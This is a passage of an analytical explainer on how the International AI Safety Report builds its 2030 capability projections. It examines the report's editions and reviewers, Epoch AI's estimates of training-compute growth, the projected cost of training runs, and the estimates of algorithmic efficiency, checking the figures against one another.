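# How the International AI Safety Report constructs capability trajectories to 2030

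## The report, its editions and the terms it uses

The International AI Safety Report is a recurring scientific assessment of general-purpose AI, meaning AI models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. Governments commissioned it at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, has chaired it from the start. The full editions cover what such systems can do, what risks they pose and how people might manage them.

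Each full edition has a section on how AI may develop. In the 2026 report, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), that section is titled "Capabilities by 2030" and takes up about twelve pages. It concludes that by 2030 AI progress could plausibly stall, slow down, continue at its recent rapid pace, or accelerate until AI systems match or exceed people at cognitive work, and that experts do not agree on which of these is most likely.

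The International AI Safety Report is written for policymakers, who face what it calls an "evidence dilemma". AI capabilities improve quickly, while evidence about the risks arrives slowly. Governments may entrench measures that do not work if they act early, or leave people exposed if they wait for conclusive data. An estimate of where capabilities could be in a few years would help them decide, but it has to rest on the same incomplete evidence.

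### Who writes it and who reviews it

More than 30 people write the report under Bengio's leadership, with Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl as lead writers of the 2026 edition. Outside specialists review early drafts. A consolidated draft then goes to senior researchers, companies, civil society organisations and the Expert Advisory Panel, whose members are nominated by governments and international organisations. The senior researchers include the economist Daron Acemoglu and the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton, Arvind Narayanan and Stuart Russell. The industry reviewers include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, so some of the firms whose progress the writers project also comment on the draft. The writers have full discretion over the content, including which comments to adopt.

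The report's writers also overlap somewhat with its sources. Much of the data on computing power comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI development, and one of Epoch's researchers, Anson Ho, belongs to the writing group. This isn't surprising in a small field, but it means the review process is not a fully independent check on those numbers.

The panel's role is limited. *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) describes the panel as helping to shape the scope of the 2024 interim report at the beginning and later giving feedback on the full draft. The 2026 edition describes the panel's contribution as "technical feedback only" and adds that neither the report nor the panel endorses any particular policy or regulatory approach, so a nominee's name in the front matter does not mean that their government endorses the report.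 The "more than 30 countries and international organisations" are 29 nations plus the United Nations, the European Union and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). The United States had a nominee on the panel for the 2024 and 2025 editions but is not on the 2026 list, although most frontier models come from there.

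The British government provides part of the secretariat through its AI Security Institute, alongside Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, and the report is Crown property. Bengio wrote in his 2024 foreword that the government had agreed to give the scientists writing it complete independence. None of the full editions recommends specific policies, though the 2026 edition's section on 2030 describes contingency planning across several scenarios as essential because of gaps in the evidence.

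### The editions

Five publications make up the series so far.

- The 2024 interim report came out in May 2024, in time for the AI Seoul Summit and about six months after the commission. Seventy-five experts contributed.
- The 2025 report, the first full edition, followed in January 2025, ahead of the AI Action Summit in Paris. Bengio (2025), in *International AI Safety Report*, counts 96 contributing experts and gives 5 December 2024 as the end of the writing period.
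- The First Key Update appeared in October 2025. It is a short report on capabilities and what they imply for risk, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report First Key Update*, and it includes test scores from as late as August 2025.
- The Second Key Update appeared in November 2025. It deals with risk management and technical safeguards, as AAP's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* describes it, and so has little bearing on the question of 2030.
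- The 2026 report, the second full edition, came out on 3 February 2026, shortly before the AI Impact Summit in India. More than 100 experts contributed, and it draws on evidence published before December 2025.

No third edition or further Key Update had turned up by early October 2026. In September, the Kenyan newspaper The Standard was still covering the February edition as news in *AI outpaces regulation as risks grow, report warns*. Separately from this series, Bengio co-chairs the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). The panel also presented a report on AI agents to the General Assembly in September, according to Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained*. The scope of the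 2026 safety report was narrowed to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, partly to complement the UN panel's broader work.

The evidence cut-offs matter more here than in most scientific assessments. In the weeks between the end of writing and the publication of the 2025 report, OpenAI announced results for a model called o3 that were well above any earlier model's on several of the hardest tests of programming, abstract reasoning and science. Bengio added a Chair's note at the front, saying that o3 had achieved a breakthrough on an abstract reasoning test that many experts, himself included, had until recently thought out of reach, and that the pace of progress might stay high or even increase. The Key Updates are meant to address this sort of problem. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl announced the first of them in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*. By October 2026,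 the newest evidence in the 2026 report was about ten months old.

### Measures of computing power and capability

The glossary of the 2026 report has entries for floating-point operations, algorithmic efficiency and inference-time scaling, but not for effective compute, time horizon or scenario, three terms readers need to follow the argument.

Training compute is the number of calculations that developers use to train a model. Its unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single arithmetic step such as an addition or a multiplication. The largest training runs have probably exceeded 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. As an illustration that is not from the 2026 report, 100,000 chips running continuously at 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second each would take between eleven and twelve days to perform that many. FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures a chip's speed rather than a total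 amount of work.

Algorithmic efficiency describes how little compute a method needs to reach a given level of performance. GPT-5 is more efficient than its predecessor GPT-4.5 in this sense, because it does better on a range of tests even though OpenAI probably trained it with less compute. The 2026 report uses the term somewhat loosely. Its glossary ties it to the resources an algorithm uses while learning from data, but its section on 2030 also counts savings in the compute a finished model uses to answer. The difference matters to anyone multiplying efficiency gains by growth in training compute.

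Effective compute is the result of that multiplication. It adjusts training compute for the fact that a calculation achieves more with a better method:

$$E_t = C_t \times \frac{A_t}{A_0}$$

Here $C_t$ is the training compute of a model in year $t$, and $A_t/A_0$ is the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a base year. If developers use five times as much compute as in the base year, and their methods have become three times as efficient, effective compute has grown fifteenfold. Both growth rates are close to yearly figures in the 2026 report, but the fifteenfold figure is not from the report. It is no more reliable than the efficiency estimate, which is the less certain of the two factors.

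Inference is the use of a model after training, and inference scaling means letting the model use more compute on each problem to get better answers. For example, researchers raised the scores of a model called s1 on competition mathematics and PhD-level science questions by allowing it more computation while it worked out its responses, without retraining it. A model's capabilities can therefore change after its training compute is fixed, and a projection based on training compute alone would not account for such changes.

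A time horizon is the length of task an AI system can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled human rather than how long the system runs. In the First Key Update, Bengio and colleagues report that the 50% time horizon of the leading systems on a set of software engineering and reasoning tasks rose from 18 minutes to over two hours within a year. A system with a 50% time horizon of two hours fails about half the time on tasks that would take a skilled human two hours.

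The length of a time horizon depends heavily on the success rate required. The 2026 report puts the best time horizon of 2025 at about 2.5 hours for 50% success and 20 to 30 minutes for 80%, so the stricter standard shortens the horizon by a factor of five or more (this comparison is not in the report). This probably explains an apparent contradiction between the report and its announcement. The report's list of key developments gives "about half an hour" as the length of some programming tasks that AI agents can reliably complete. On publication day, the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report announced in *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) that systems could complete some software tasks that would take a programmer "multiple hours". Both can be true, but they give rather different impressions of where the trend starts.

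### Scenarios and forecasts

From here on, a path is a course that AI capabilities might take up to 2030, and a scenario is a description of one path. The 2026 report presents four scenarios, which the OECD developed. Each describes what AI systems can do in 2030, how developers got there and a historical parallel. The scenarios are meant to be plausible. A forecast makes a stronger claim, because it gives an outcome a probability or names a median date or value.

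The 2026 report contains both forecasts and scenarios. In a study by the Forecasting Research Institute, which collects and compares expert predictions, experts gave a 50% chance that AI models would answer 75% of the undergraduate-level problems in FrontierMath, a set of unpublished mathematics problems, by 2030. Readers will be able to check the actual scores in 2030. One result is weak evidence of the forecasters' accuracy, since a 50% chance is compatible with either outcome, but over many forecasts readers can check whether events given a 50% chance happened about half the time. Scenarios can't be scored this way because they have no probabilities attached. If progress has slowed by 2030, that won't show that the scenario of accelerating progress was mistaken. Only an outcome outside all four scenarios would count clearly against the set.

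A third kind of statement falls between the two. The International AI Safety Report 2026 says that if capabilities keep improving at their current rate, AI systems will by 2030 complete well-scoped software engineering tasks that would take human engineers multiple days. The outcome is definite enough to check, but the report attaches no probability to the current rate continuing, so under the definitions above the statement extends a trend and is not a forecast. It is easy to quote without the "if", which makes it sound like a prediction that the report did not make.

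### From inputs to scenarios in five steps

The argument in "Capabilities by 2030" runs from present data to the four scenarios. The writers do not number its steps, and much of the detail on the second one sits in a technical supplement at the end of the section, but the reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. Project the inputs. The writers take recent growth in training compute, algorithmic efficiency and training data, and extend it to 2030. Training compute for the most compute-intensive models, for instance, has grown about fivefold a year.
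2. Check the projection against physical limits. Power supply, chip production and the stock of usable data could each stop the growth. The writers judge continued growth technically feasible until around 2030, although they do not know whether investors will keep paying for it.
3. Infer capabilities. Larger inputs are of interest only if they produce more able systems, so the writers turn to test scores, time horizons and expert forecasts. They also warn that researchers cannot reliably predict when specific capabilities will emerge.
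4. Describe scenarios. The possible outcomes become four accounts of the world in 2030, from a plateau to AI systems comparable to human remote workers.
5. Decide whether to weight the scenarios. The writers could have attached a probability to each, or ranked them. They call all four plausible and stop there.

The steps can affect one another. If AI systems take over a growing share of AI research, the capabilities inferred in the third step would speed up the algorithmic progress assumed in the first, and the projection would need to be redone with faster growth. Disappointing capabilities could instead discourage investors, leaving less money for compute. The International AI Safety Report 2026 discusses both possibilities, but its initial projection includes neither and carries recent growth rates forward.

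## Projecting training compute and the money behind it

A projection of training compute needs a starting amount, a yearly growth factor and a number of years. If $C_0$ is the compute used for the largest model in the starting year and $g$ is the growth factor, then after $n$ years the largest model uses

$$C_n = C_0 \times g^n$$

Because growth compounds, small changes in the annual rate or the number of years change the result a lot. Five years of growth at 4x a year multiply compute by 1,024, while five years at 5x multiply it by 3,125. A sixth year at 5x multiplies it by five again, so "by 2030" is rather imprecise because it can mean the start or the end of that year.

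The 2025 report put the growth in training compute at about 4x a year, or one doubling every six months. It projected that the largest models would use roughly 100 times the training compute of GPT-4, the OpenAI model released in March 2023, by the end of 2026, and around 10,000 times as much by the end of the decade. These projections are roughly consistent with the growth rate. At exactly 4x a year from GPT-4's release, compute would pass 100 times GPT-4's level in the summer of 2026 and 10,000 times in late 2029. If the decade is counted as ending in 2030, the figure would be nearly 50,000 times.

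The 2025 edition uses two slightly different baselines. The main text compares future models with GPT-4, while the summary compares them with the most compute-intensive models of 2023. Epoch AI estimates that training took 2×10<sup>25</sup> FLOP for GPT-4 and 5×10<sup>25</sup> for Gemini Ultra, which Google released in December 2023. This 2.5-fold difference hardly matters in a projection this rough, but it does matter when checking the figure for 2026.

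For the 2026 report, Bengio and colleagues raised the rate to about 5x a year and concluded that by 2030 the largest models could use roughly 3,000 times more compute than today's. The 3,000 is 5<sup>5</sup>, or 3,125, rounded down, so the starting year must be 2025. Moving from 4x to 5x triples the projected five-year growth, but it isn't evidence that growth sped up between the two editions, because the 2025 figure describes notable AI systems since 2010 and the 2026 figure describes only the most compute-intensive models.

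### How Epoch AI estimates the growth rate

Both editions take their rates from Epoch AI, which keeps a database of notable models. A model qualifies if it set a record on a recognised benchmark, is historically important, is widely used, or has a paper with more than 1,000 citations. Epoch AI estimates the training compute of as many of these models as it can, plots the logarithm of compute against release date and fits a straight line. The slope of the line gives the yearly growth factor.

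Developers often don't publish their training compute figures, so many of the data points are estimates. Bengio says they are probably accurate within a factor of two, or a factor of five for recent models whose developers disclosed little, such as GPT-4.

The slope depends on which models go into the fit. Epoch AI tried several selections in 2024, with these results:

| Models in the fit | Period | Growth per year (90% interval) | Five years at that rate |
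|---|---|---|---|
| All notable models | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1x (3.7x to 4.6x) | about 1,200x |
| Ten largest at any time | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3x (4.9x to 5.7x) | about 4,200x |
| Ten largest, without two AlphaGo systems | after 2018 | 4.2x (3.6x to 4.9x) | about 1,300x |
| Ten largest, with the AlphaGo systems | after 2018 | 3.3x (2.8x to 4.1x) | about 400x |
| Ten largest language models | after mid-2020 | 5.0x (3.1x to 7.3x) | about 3,100x |

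The right-hand column, which is not Epoch AI's, shows how much the 2030 total depends on choices that look minor in the yearly rate. For example, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero played the board game Go, and most of their training compute went into simulating games. Epoch AI's researchers had good reason to treat them as outliers, but leaving them out more than triples the five-year total. The researchers summarised the evidence as growth of 4x to 5x a year, though they were less sure of this for the frontier than for notable models overall.

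Epoch AI also tested the rate against history. GPT-3, from May 2020, used about 3×10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. Growth of 4x a year from that point would put the largest model at 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP by March 2023, and growth of 5x would put it at 3×10<sup>25</sup>. GPT-4's estimated 2×10<sup>25</sup> lies between the two. This is a fairly easy test, because the data behind the 4x to 5x rate already included GPT-4. Epoch AI then repeated the exercise using only models from before GPT-3, which is closer to projecting to 2030 from today. The fitted rate was either 3.2x or 6.9x, depending on how the models were selected. Over five years those rates give about 340x and 15,600x, and the 2026 report's 3,000x is well within that range.

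A more recent summary by Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown 5x a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4x to 6x. It lists Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5×10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. That is 25 times GPT-4's compute some 28 months later, or growth of 4x a year. Two uncertain data points aren't enough to overturn a fitted trend, but this rate is closer to the 2025 report's than to the 2026 report's.

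### The 125-fold figure

The 2026 report also gives a much smaller figure than 3,000x. In the key information that opens the section on 2030, Bengio and colleagues mention forecasts in which the largest models' training compute grows 125-fold by 2030, with enough energy, chips and data to allow it. The 3,000x figure appears shortly afterwards in the main text. The technical supplement at the end of the section gives a third figure, 10,000 times GPT-4's compute by 2030, in wording carried over from the 2025 report.

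The 125-fold figure has no citation, and neither do the other bullets in that summary. Since 125 is 5<sup>3</sup>, it could represent three years of growth at the usual fivefold annual rate. In that case the baseline would be the models of 2027, and the two figures would describe the same training run in 2030. But the sentence gives no baseline, and a reader in February 2026 would probably assume that the growth starts then.

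A lower growth rate would also produce the 125x figure, since compute grows 125-fold in five years at 2.6x a year, or in four years at 3.3x. The second rate is close to the 3.2x a year that Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* gives for training runs of a fixed length. A run 125 times larger than Grok 4 would also be about 3,100 times larger than GPT-4, so mixing up the two baselines could produce both the 125x and 3,000x figures. However, the main text compares future models with today's, which rules out GPT-4 as the baseline for the 3,000x figure.

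The most likely sources have different headline figures. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, commissioned by Google DeepMind and published in September 2025, projects 1,000 times the compute of today's leading models. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), the OECD paper behind the four scenarios, says that frontier training compute has more than quadrupled each year since 2010. Its annex extrapolates trends, and the 125-fold figure may come from a similar calculation, but the 2026 Safety Report doesn't connect the two. A 2027 baseline seems the simplest explanation, but that is a guess, and the question can't be settled without a citation.

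The table puts the figures in the same unit to show how far apart they are. It uses Grok 4 as the largest model of 2025 and assumes that the 125-fold growth starts there.

| Projection for 2030 | As stated | In FLOP | Multiple of GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 report, key information | 125x, no baseline | 6×10<sup>28</sup> | about 3,000 |
| 2025 report, and supplement to the 2026 report | 10,000x GPT-4 | 2×10<sup>29</sup> | 10,000 |
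| Epoch AI, *AI in 2030* | 1,000x today's models | 5×10<sup>29</sup> | 25,000 |
| 2026 report, main text | 3,000x today's models | 1.5×10<sup>30</sup> | 75,000 |

The 2026 report contains both the largest and the smallest projection, and the largest is about 25 times the smallest. The 3,000x figure is better to quote as a continuation of the trend because it has sources and a stated baseline. Any use of the 125x figure should mention that its starting point is unknown.

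### What the largest run would cost

The section on 2030 does not price the run it projects, but the two editions together contain enough to work out a rough figure. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of a current frontier training run at approximately $500 million in computational resources alone. One of their two sources for this is an analysis of Grok 4, so the cost and the compute baseline refer to roughly the same run. In the 2025 report, Bengio estimated that a dollar buys 1.35 times more computing power each year. If $M$ is the growth in compute over five years, the cost in 2030 is

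$$\$0.5\text{ billion} \times \frac{M}{1.35^5}$$

Hardware improves by a factor of about 4.5 over five years. A 3,000-fold increase in compute therefore implies a cost of roughly $330 billion for one run, and a 125-fold increase implies roughly $14 billion. The $14 billion figure applies only if the 125-fold growth starts in 2025. If it starts in 2027, both increases lead to the same run, which costs about $330 billion, so the missing baseline changes the estimate by more than $300 billion.

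By this estimate, the cost of the largest run grows 3.7x a year, reaching about $1.9 billion in 2026, $7 billion in 2027, $25 billion in 2028 and $94 billion in 2029. Most of the total falls in 2028 and 2029. The figures for 2026 and 2027 agree with the 2026 report, in which Bengio and colleagues expect the next generation of models to cost $1 billion to $10 billion each.

The $330 billion figure is probably too high. Epoch AI expects the full computing cluster used to train a leading model in 2030 to cost about $200 billion, close to 1% of the United States' present GDP. It expects the amortised cost of developing an individual model to be only billions of dollars. Amortised cost is the share of the hardware's price assigned to one model, since the chips will later be used for other work. *AI in 2030* projects a smaller increase in compute, 1,000x, but the formula above still gives a cost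 of more than $110 billion for such a run.

Past spending also points to a lower amount. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) estimates that the amortised cost of the most compute-intensive models has grown 2.4x a year since 2016, with a 95% interval of 2.0x to 3.1x, and that the largest runs will cost more than a billion dollars by 2027 if the trend continues. At 2.4x a year, a cost of $500 million in 2025 would grow to about $40 billion in 2030, with a range of $16 billion to $143 billion across the interval. These costs include research staff as well as chips. Both were among the largest expenses for GPT-4 and Gemini, while energy accounted for only 2% to 6%.

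Compute grew 4x to 5x a year over much the same period, so developers must have been getting about 2 times as much training compute per dollar each year, or slightly less, rather than 1.35 times as much. The periods and sets of models don't match exactly, but the gap is too large to ignore. Part of it may come from better utilisation, which is the share of a chip's theoretical speed that a training run actually achieves. Raising utilisation from 30% to 45% gets 50% more compute from the same chips in the same time. Lower numerical precision also helps, because chips can perform more operations per second on numbers with fewer digits, and each operation still counts as one FLOP. If developers keep finding savings like these, a cost of some tens of billions of dollars looks more plausible than $330 billion for a 3,000-fold increase. Both savings have limits, however, since utilisation can't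 exceed 100% and training needs numbers with some minimum precision.

Longer training runs reduce the number of chips a developer has to own at once, and so the money needed up front, but they don't make each calculation cheaper. A developer that pays for chips by the hour spends the same on 1,000 chips for two months as on 2,000 chips for one month. Epoch AI breaks past growth in training compute down into chips that are 1.41 times faster each year, 1.69 times as many chips and runs 1.53 times as long. Multiplied together, these give 3.6x rather than the 4.2x trend, because some of the data are missing for many models. The number of chip-hours in a run has therefore grown about 2.6x a year, which is reasonably close to the 2.4x growth in costs.

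Runs can't keep getting longer at that pace. In five years they would last more than eight times as long, so a run that takes three months today would take over two years. A developer that starts a long run is also tied to the chips and methods available at the start, and at some point it would do better to wait for improved ones. Epoch AI uses this trade-off to estimate the longest run worth doing. If run lengths stopped growing, compute would grow 3.2x a year instead of 4.8x, according to Epoch AI's fit to 19 models. Five years at 3.2x would give about 340 times today's compute. Staying on the 3,000x path would then require buying many more chips.

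### Whether the money will continue

Investment is the main reason training compute has grown so quickly. The 2025 International AI Safety Report reached that conclusion by comparing the 4x annual growth in training compute with the 1.35x annual improvement in compute per dollar. The remaining growth, about 3x a year, had to come mostly from companies expanding their stock of chips. Epoch AI likewise attributes most of the growth since 2010 to higher spending.

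The leading companies can also still buy a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used around 10% to 15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025, up from a year before, and that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half. Rising revenue and funding allow these companies to add compute faster than the world's supply grows. Once their share is large, their growth will depend more directly on how fast manufacturers can produce chips.

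Bengio and colleagues cite Meta's plan to spend up to $65 billion in 2025 and OpenAI's plan to spend $500 billion over a longer period. A $14 billion training run would use about a fifth of Meta's $65 billion budget, and a $330 billion run would cost about five times the full budget. A company also couldn't spend its whole budget on one training run, because the same data centres serve customers and run experiments. Research and development accounts for most of AI companies' compute spending.

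Revenue would eventually have to justify these sums. Epoch AI reports that the revenues of frontier AI companies have grown 3x a year in the last couple of years and would exceed hundreds of billions of dollars before 2030 at that pace. Whether this is enough depends on how fast the cost of the largest training run grows. If it keeps growing 2.4x a year, as it has in the past, its share of revenue will fall by about two-thirds between 2025 and 2030, and the projection looks affordable. If only hardware improvement holds the cost down, it will grow 3.7x a year and take up almost three times as large a share of revenue in 2030 as in 2025, leaving a widening gap for investors to fill. The projection is also somewhat circular, because revenue growth depends on customers paying for capabilities that the additional compute has yet to produce.

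In the 2026 report, Bengio and colleagues call the investments a bet on uncertain returns and note that consumer trust in AI systems is still low on average and that many enterprises struggle to adopt them. If returns are weak, companies may sharply cut their spending on scaling. The 5x annual growth in compute would then slow substantially, and further gains would depend more on better algorithms. Epoch AI also lists a change in investor sentiment among the most credible reasons why growth might depart from the trend.

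OpenAI's recent models show that a developer can choose not to pursue larger training runs even when money is plentiful. GPT-4.5 improved about as much as earlier experience with scaling would suggest, but OpenAI discontinued it, which Bengio and colleagues take as a sign that more scaling may not always bring proportional economic value. Researchers at Epoch AI estimate that its successor, GPT-5, used less training compute. In the title of their analysis, they add that GPT-6 probably won't, so they saw a temporary dip rather than the end of the trend. A company's newest flagship model may therefore not be its largest, which a trend line through record-breaking runs can hide.

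### Checking the 100-fold projection for 2026

The first of these projections is for the end of 2026. The 2025 report's figure of 100 times GPT-4's compute corresponds to 2×10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, or 5×10<sup>27</sup> if the baseline is Gemini Ultra. Grok 4 had reached a quarter of the lower figure by July 2025. If compute grows 4x a year from there, the largest run at the end of 2026 would use nearly 4×10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, which passes the lower figure but not the higher one. Cost is unlikely to prevent a run of 2×10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, which by the formula above would cost about $1.3 billion at the end of 2026.

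It is not publicly known whether anyone has carried out such a run. No public estimate of training compute for the leading closed models of 2026 had turned up by early October, and Grok 4 was still the largest run in Epoch AI's summary. The absence of a larger known run is weak evidence about actual growth, because the developers with the biggest clusters don't have to publish their compute figures.

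An outside estimate would help, but it might not settle the question. If researchers estimated a 2026 model's training compute at 2×10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, accurate to within a factor of five, the true figure could be anywhere from 20 to 500 times GPT-4's compute, even if the GPT-4 estimate were exact. The lower end is less than Grok 4's compute. A firm answer would probably require a developer to disclose the compute itself, or at least the number of chips, the length of the run and the utilisation.

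## Adding algorithmic efficiency and inference scaling

Algorithmic efficiency is harder to measure than training compute. An outsider can estimate compute from the number of chips and how long they ran, but can judge the efficiency of a method only by comparing models. If a 2023 model matches a 2020 model's performance using an eighth of the compute, methods have become eight times as efficient in three years. Such pairs are rare because developers usually improve their methods and add compute at the same time.

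The 2026 report relies on *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which fitted a single statistical model to many language models. Anson Ho, one of the paper's two joint first authors, is also the Epoch AI researcher in the report's writing group.

### How the estimate works

The starting point is a scaling law, an equation that relates the size of a training run to its result. The result is the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next piece of text, so lower is better:

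$$L = L_{\min} + \frac{a}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{b}{D^{\beta}}$$

$N$ is the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the model, and $D$ is the amount of training data. $L_{\min}$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited size and data. Ho and colleagues then assume that better methods make each parameter and each piece of data worth more every year:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = N e^{n(Y-Y_0)}, \qquad D_{\text{eff}} = D e^{d(Y-Y_0)}$$

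$Y$ is the year of publication and $Y_0$ is a reference year. Training compute is roughly proportional to $N \times D$, so better methods multiply effective compute by $e^{n+d}$ each year. The rounded coefficients in the appendix imply an $n$ of about 0.06 and a $d$ of about 0.90, which gives growth of 2.6x a year (this calculation is not in the study). Nearly all of the gain comes from the data term. This could be because algorithms learn more from the same text or because developers choose better text, and the method can't separate the two effects.

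The researchers collected more than 400 models and had enough information to use 231, published between 2012 and 2023. To stop a few papers from dominating, they kept at most three models from each, which removed about 50 more. They measured performance on Penn Treebank and two versions of WikiText, which are text collections long used to test language models. They tried about 90 versions of the equation and checked how well each predicted the performance of models left out of the fit. Their preferred version drops $L_{\min}$, which they couldn't estimate reliably from the data.

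By this method, the compute needed for a given performance halves every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval: 4.5 to 14.3 months). That is 2.7x a year (1.8x to 6.3x), which explains the 2x to 6x in the 2026 report. The round figure of 3x may come from another result in the same study, a 22,000-fold gain between 2014 and 2023, which works out to 3.0x a year. The 22,000-fold gain is an extrapolation, though, and Ho and colleagues point out that no pair of models in their data shows a gain that large.

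The interval is wide mainly because methods and compute improved together, which makes their effects hard to separate. Data from before 2017 are also sparse. The combined effect of $n$ and $d$ differs significantly from zero, but neither does separately. Even the 2x to 6x range assumes that the preferred equation is correct. Pooling the ten best-performing equations gives a halving time of 7.8 months, with an interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months, or 1.6x to 256x a year. A rate of 256x isn't believable, but the data alone do little to rule out very fast rates.

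As a more direct check, the researchers looked at how much compute later models needed to match three older ones. The compute needed halved every 14.9 months for Megatron-LM, 5.9 months for GPT-2 and 6.9 months for Gopher, equivalent to efficiency gains of 1.7x, 4.1x and 3.3x a year. These rates are within or close to the 2x to 6x range, but they vary a lot with the choice of older model.

### The figure in each edition

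The 2024 interim report estimated that algorithmic efficiency was growing 1.5x to 3x a year. The range probably came from its statement that efficiency had grown tenfold every two to five years across image classification, game-playing and language modelling, which is 1.6x to 3.2x a year. If so, the range reflected differences between fields more than uncertainty about language models. The 2025 report gave a single figure of 3x a year for pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, and marked it as more uncertain than the other growth rates.

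The 2026 report then doubled the top of the range to 6x. The new range is the confidence interval for language models from Ho and colleagues' study, which came out in March 2024. The interim report had already used that study's halving time of about eight months, so the increase doesn't mean that progress had sped up.

The International AI Safety Report describes the figure in several ways. Its discussion of challenges for policymakers gives 3x as the estimate and 2x to 6x as the rates that studies can't rule out, which is closest to the evidence. The key information at the start of the section presents 2x to 6x as a projection for coming years. Elsewhere, the report calls the figure a yearly "performance gain", which is misleading because a model that needs a sixth of the compute is not six times as good. The study itself makes no forecast. It notes that progress could slow if the easiest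 improvements have already been made, or speed up as more people and money go into finding new ones.

### Combining efficiency with compute

Bengio and colleagues put the two growth rates side by side without multiplying them. With training compute growing 5x a year, the combined figures are as follows (the calculation is not from the 2026 report):

| Efficiency gain per year | Effective compute per year | Efficiency alone over five years | Effective compute over five years |
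|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 10x | 32x | 100,000x |
| 3x | 15x | 243x | about 760,000x |
| 6x | 30x | 7,776x | about 24 million x |

After five years, the high and low ends of the efficiency range differ by a factor of 243, while the largest and smallest projections of training compute for 2030 differed by a factor of about 25. The efficiency gap becomes so large because the interval describes the average rate over a long period, and an error in that average compounds every year. Differences between good and bad years would partly cancel out.

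The assumed rate of algorithmic efficiency growth also determines whether efficiency or compute contributes more. On a logarithmic scale, efficiency supplies about 30% of the growth in effective compute if it improves 2x a year, 41% at 3x and 53% at 6x. Historically, compute seems to have mattered more. Ho and colleagues attribute 60% to 95% of past performance gains to larger models and datasets, and the rest to better algorithms.

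### The claim of 10 to 100 times less compute

Efficiency gains can also be measured as a fall in the compute needed for a fixed capability. In the 2026 report, Bengio and colleagues write that gains at the "upper bound" of today's estimates could cut this compute by a factor of 10 to 100 by 2030.

The arithmetic doesn't support this. At 6x a year, a tenfold saving takes about 15 months and a hundredfold saving about two years and seven months, which is autumn 2028 if counted from February 2026. Four years at that rate would give a saving of about 1,300x, and five years about 7,800x. A saving of 10x to 100x over four years needs only 1.8x to 3.2x a year, which runs from the bottom of the range to roughly its centre. Either "upper bound" is a mistake or the stated saving is much too small.

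The smaller saving may still be the better guess. After a 1,300-fold saving, a model that takes 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to train today would need about 8×10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, roughly a quarter of what GPT-3 used in 2020. It is hard to believe that anyone could match today's largest models with that little compute by 2030. Ho and colleagues caution against reading their results this way, and say they have no compelling evidence that modern methods could make extremely small models perform like much larger ones.

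### Whether the gains depend on scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which innovations had produced the 22,000-fold gain. They took a small language model with modern features, changed one feature at a time, and measured how much compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Most features saved less than half of the compute. Together they gave a 7.9x gain over the LSTM, an older kind of network, although multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7x. Even after adding other innovations from the literature, the researchers could explain less than 100x at small scale.

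They then trained LSTMs and transformers, the design behind most current language models, at a range of sizes. The transformer's advantage grew with scale. It needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a fairly high loss and 29 times less to reach a lower one, and the fitted trend implies a gap of about 77x at 2017 compute levels. Ho and colleagues' statistical fit gave a gain of only 7.2x, with an interval of 3.3x to 45.7x.

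Gundlach and colleagues extend these trends to 2023 and account for a total gain of 3,360x. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of it comes from the move from LSTMs to transformers and a better split of compute between model size and training data. Both changes bring larger gains in larger training runs. The main weakness is that the total is extrapolated a long way, from experiments whose largest model had about 29 million parameters. It is also 6.5 times smaller than the original estimate of 22,000x, though part of that gap might not be real. Gundlach and colleagues cite an argument by Whitfill that the original estimate could be about ten times too high, because it doesn't fully separate better methods from larger scale. Spread over nine years, a tenfold cut would only lower the yearly rate from 3.0x to about 2.4x.

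If efficiency gains depend on scale, the effective-compute formula needs correcting. It treats compute and efficiency as separate factors, but some of the measured efficiency would exist only because compute was growing. A shortage of money or chips would then slow both, and the path with less compute would be worse than the table suggests. Small developers would also save much less than those at the frontier, which is another reason to doubt a 1,300-fold reduction.

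The choice of baseline also matters for projections to 2030. A transformer's advantage over an LSTM keeps growing as both get larger, so efficiency measured against LSTMs rises with scale even without new inventions. A projection from 2025 should use gains over the methods of 2025, which already include the transformer, so the same growth in scale adds nothing. Removing the two scale-dependent changes from the 3,360x leaves about 2.6x, or 1.2x a year if the gains came between 2017 and 2023. Adding the highest estimates that the researchers cite for better data and better ways of splitting text into units raises the yearly rate to about 1.5x. The researchers did not calculate these yearly rates, which leave out everything since 2023 and so are a poor forecast. But they suggest that 2x a year is not a safe lower bound without another change as large as the transformer.

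### Inference scaling and the s1 plot

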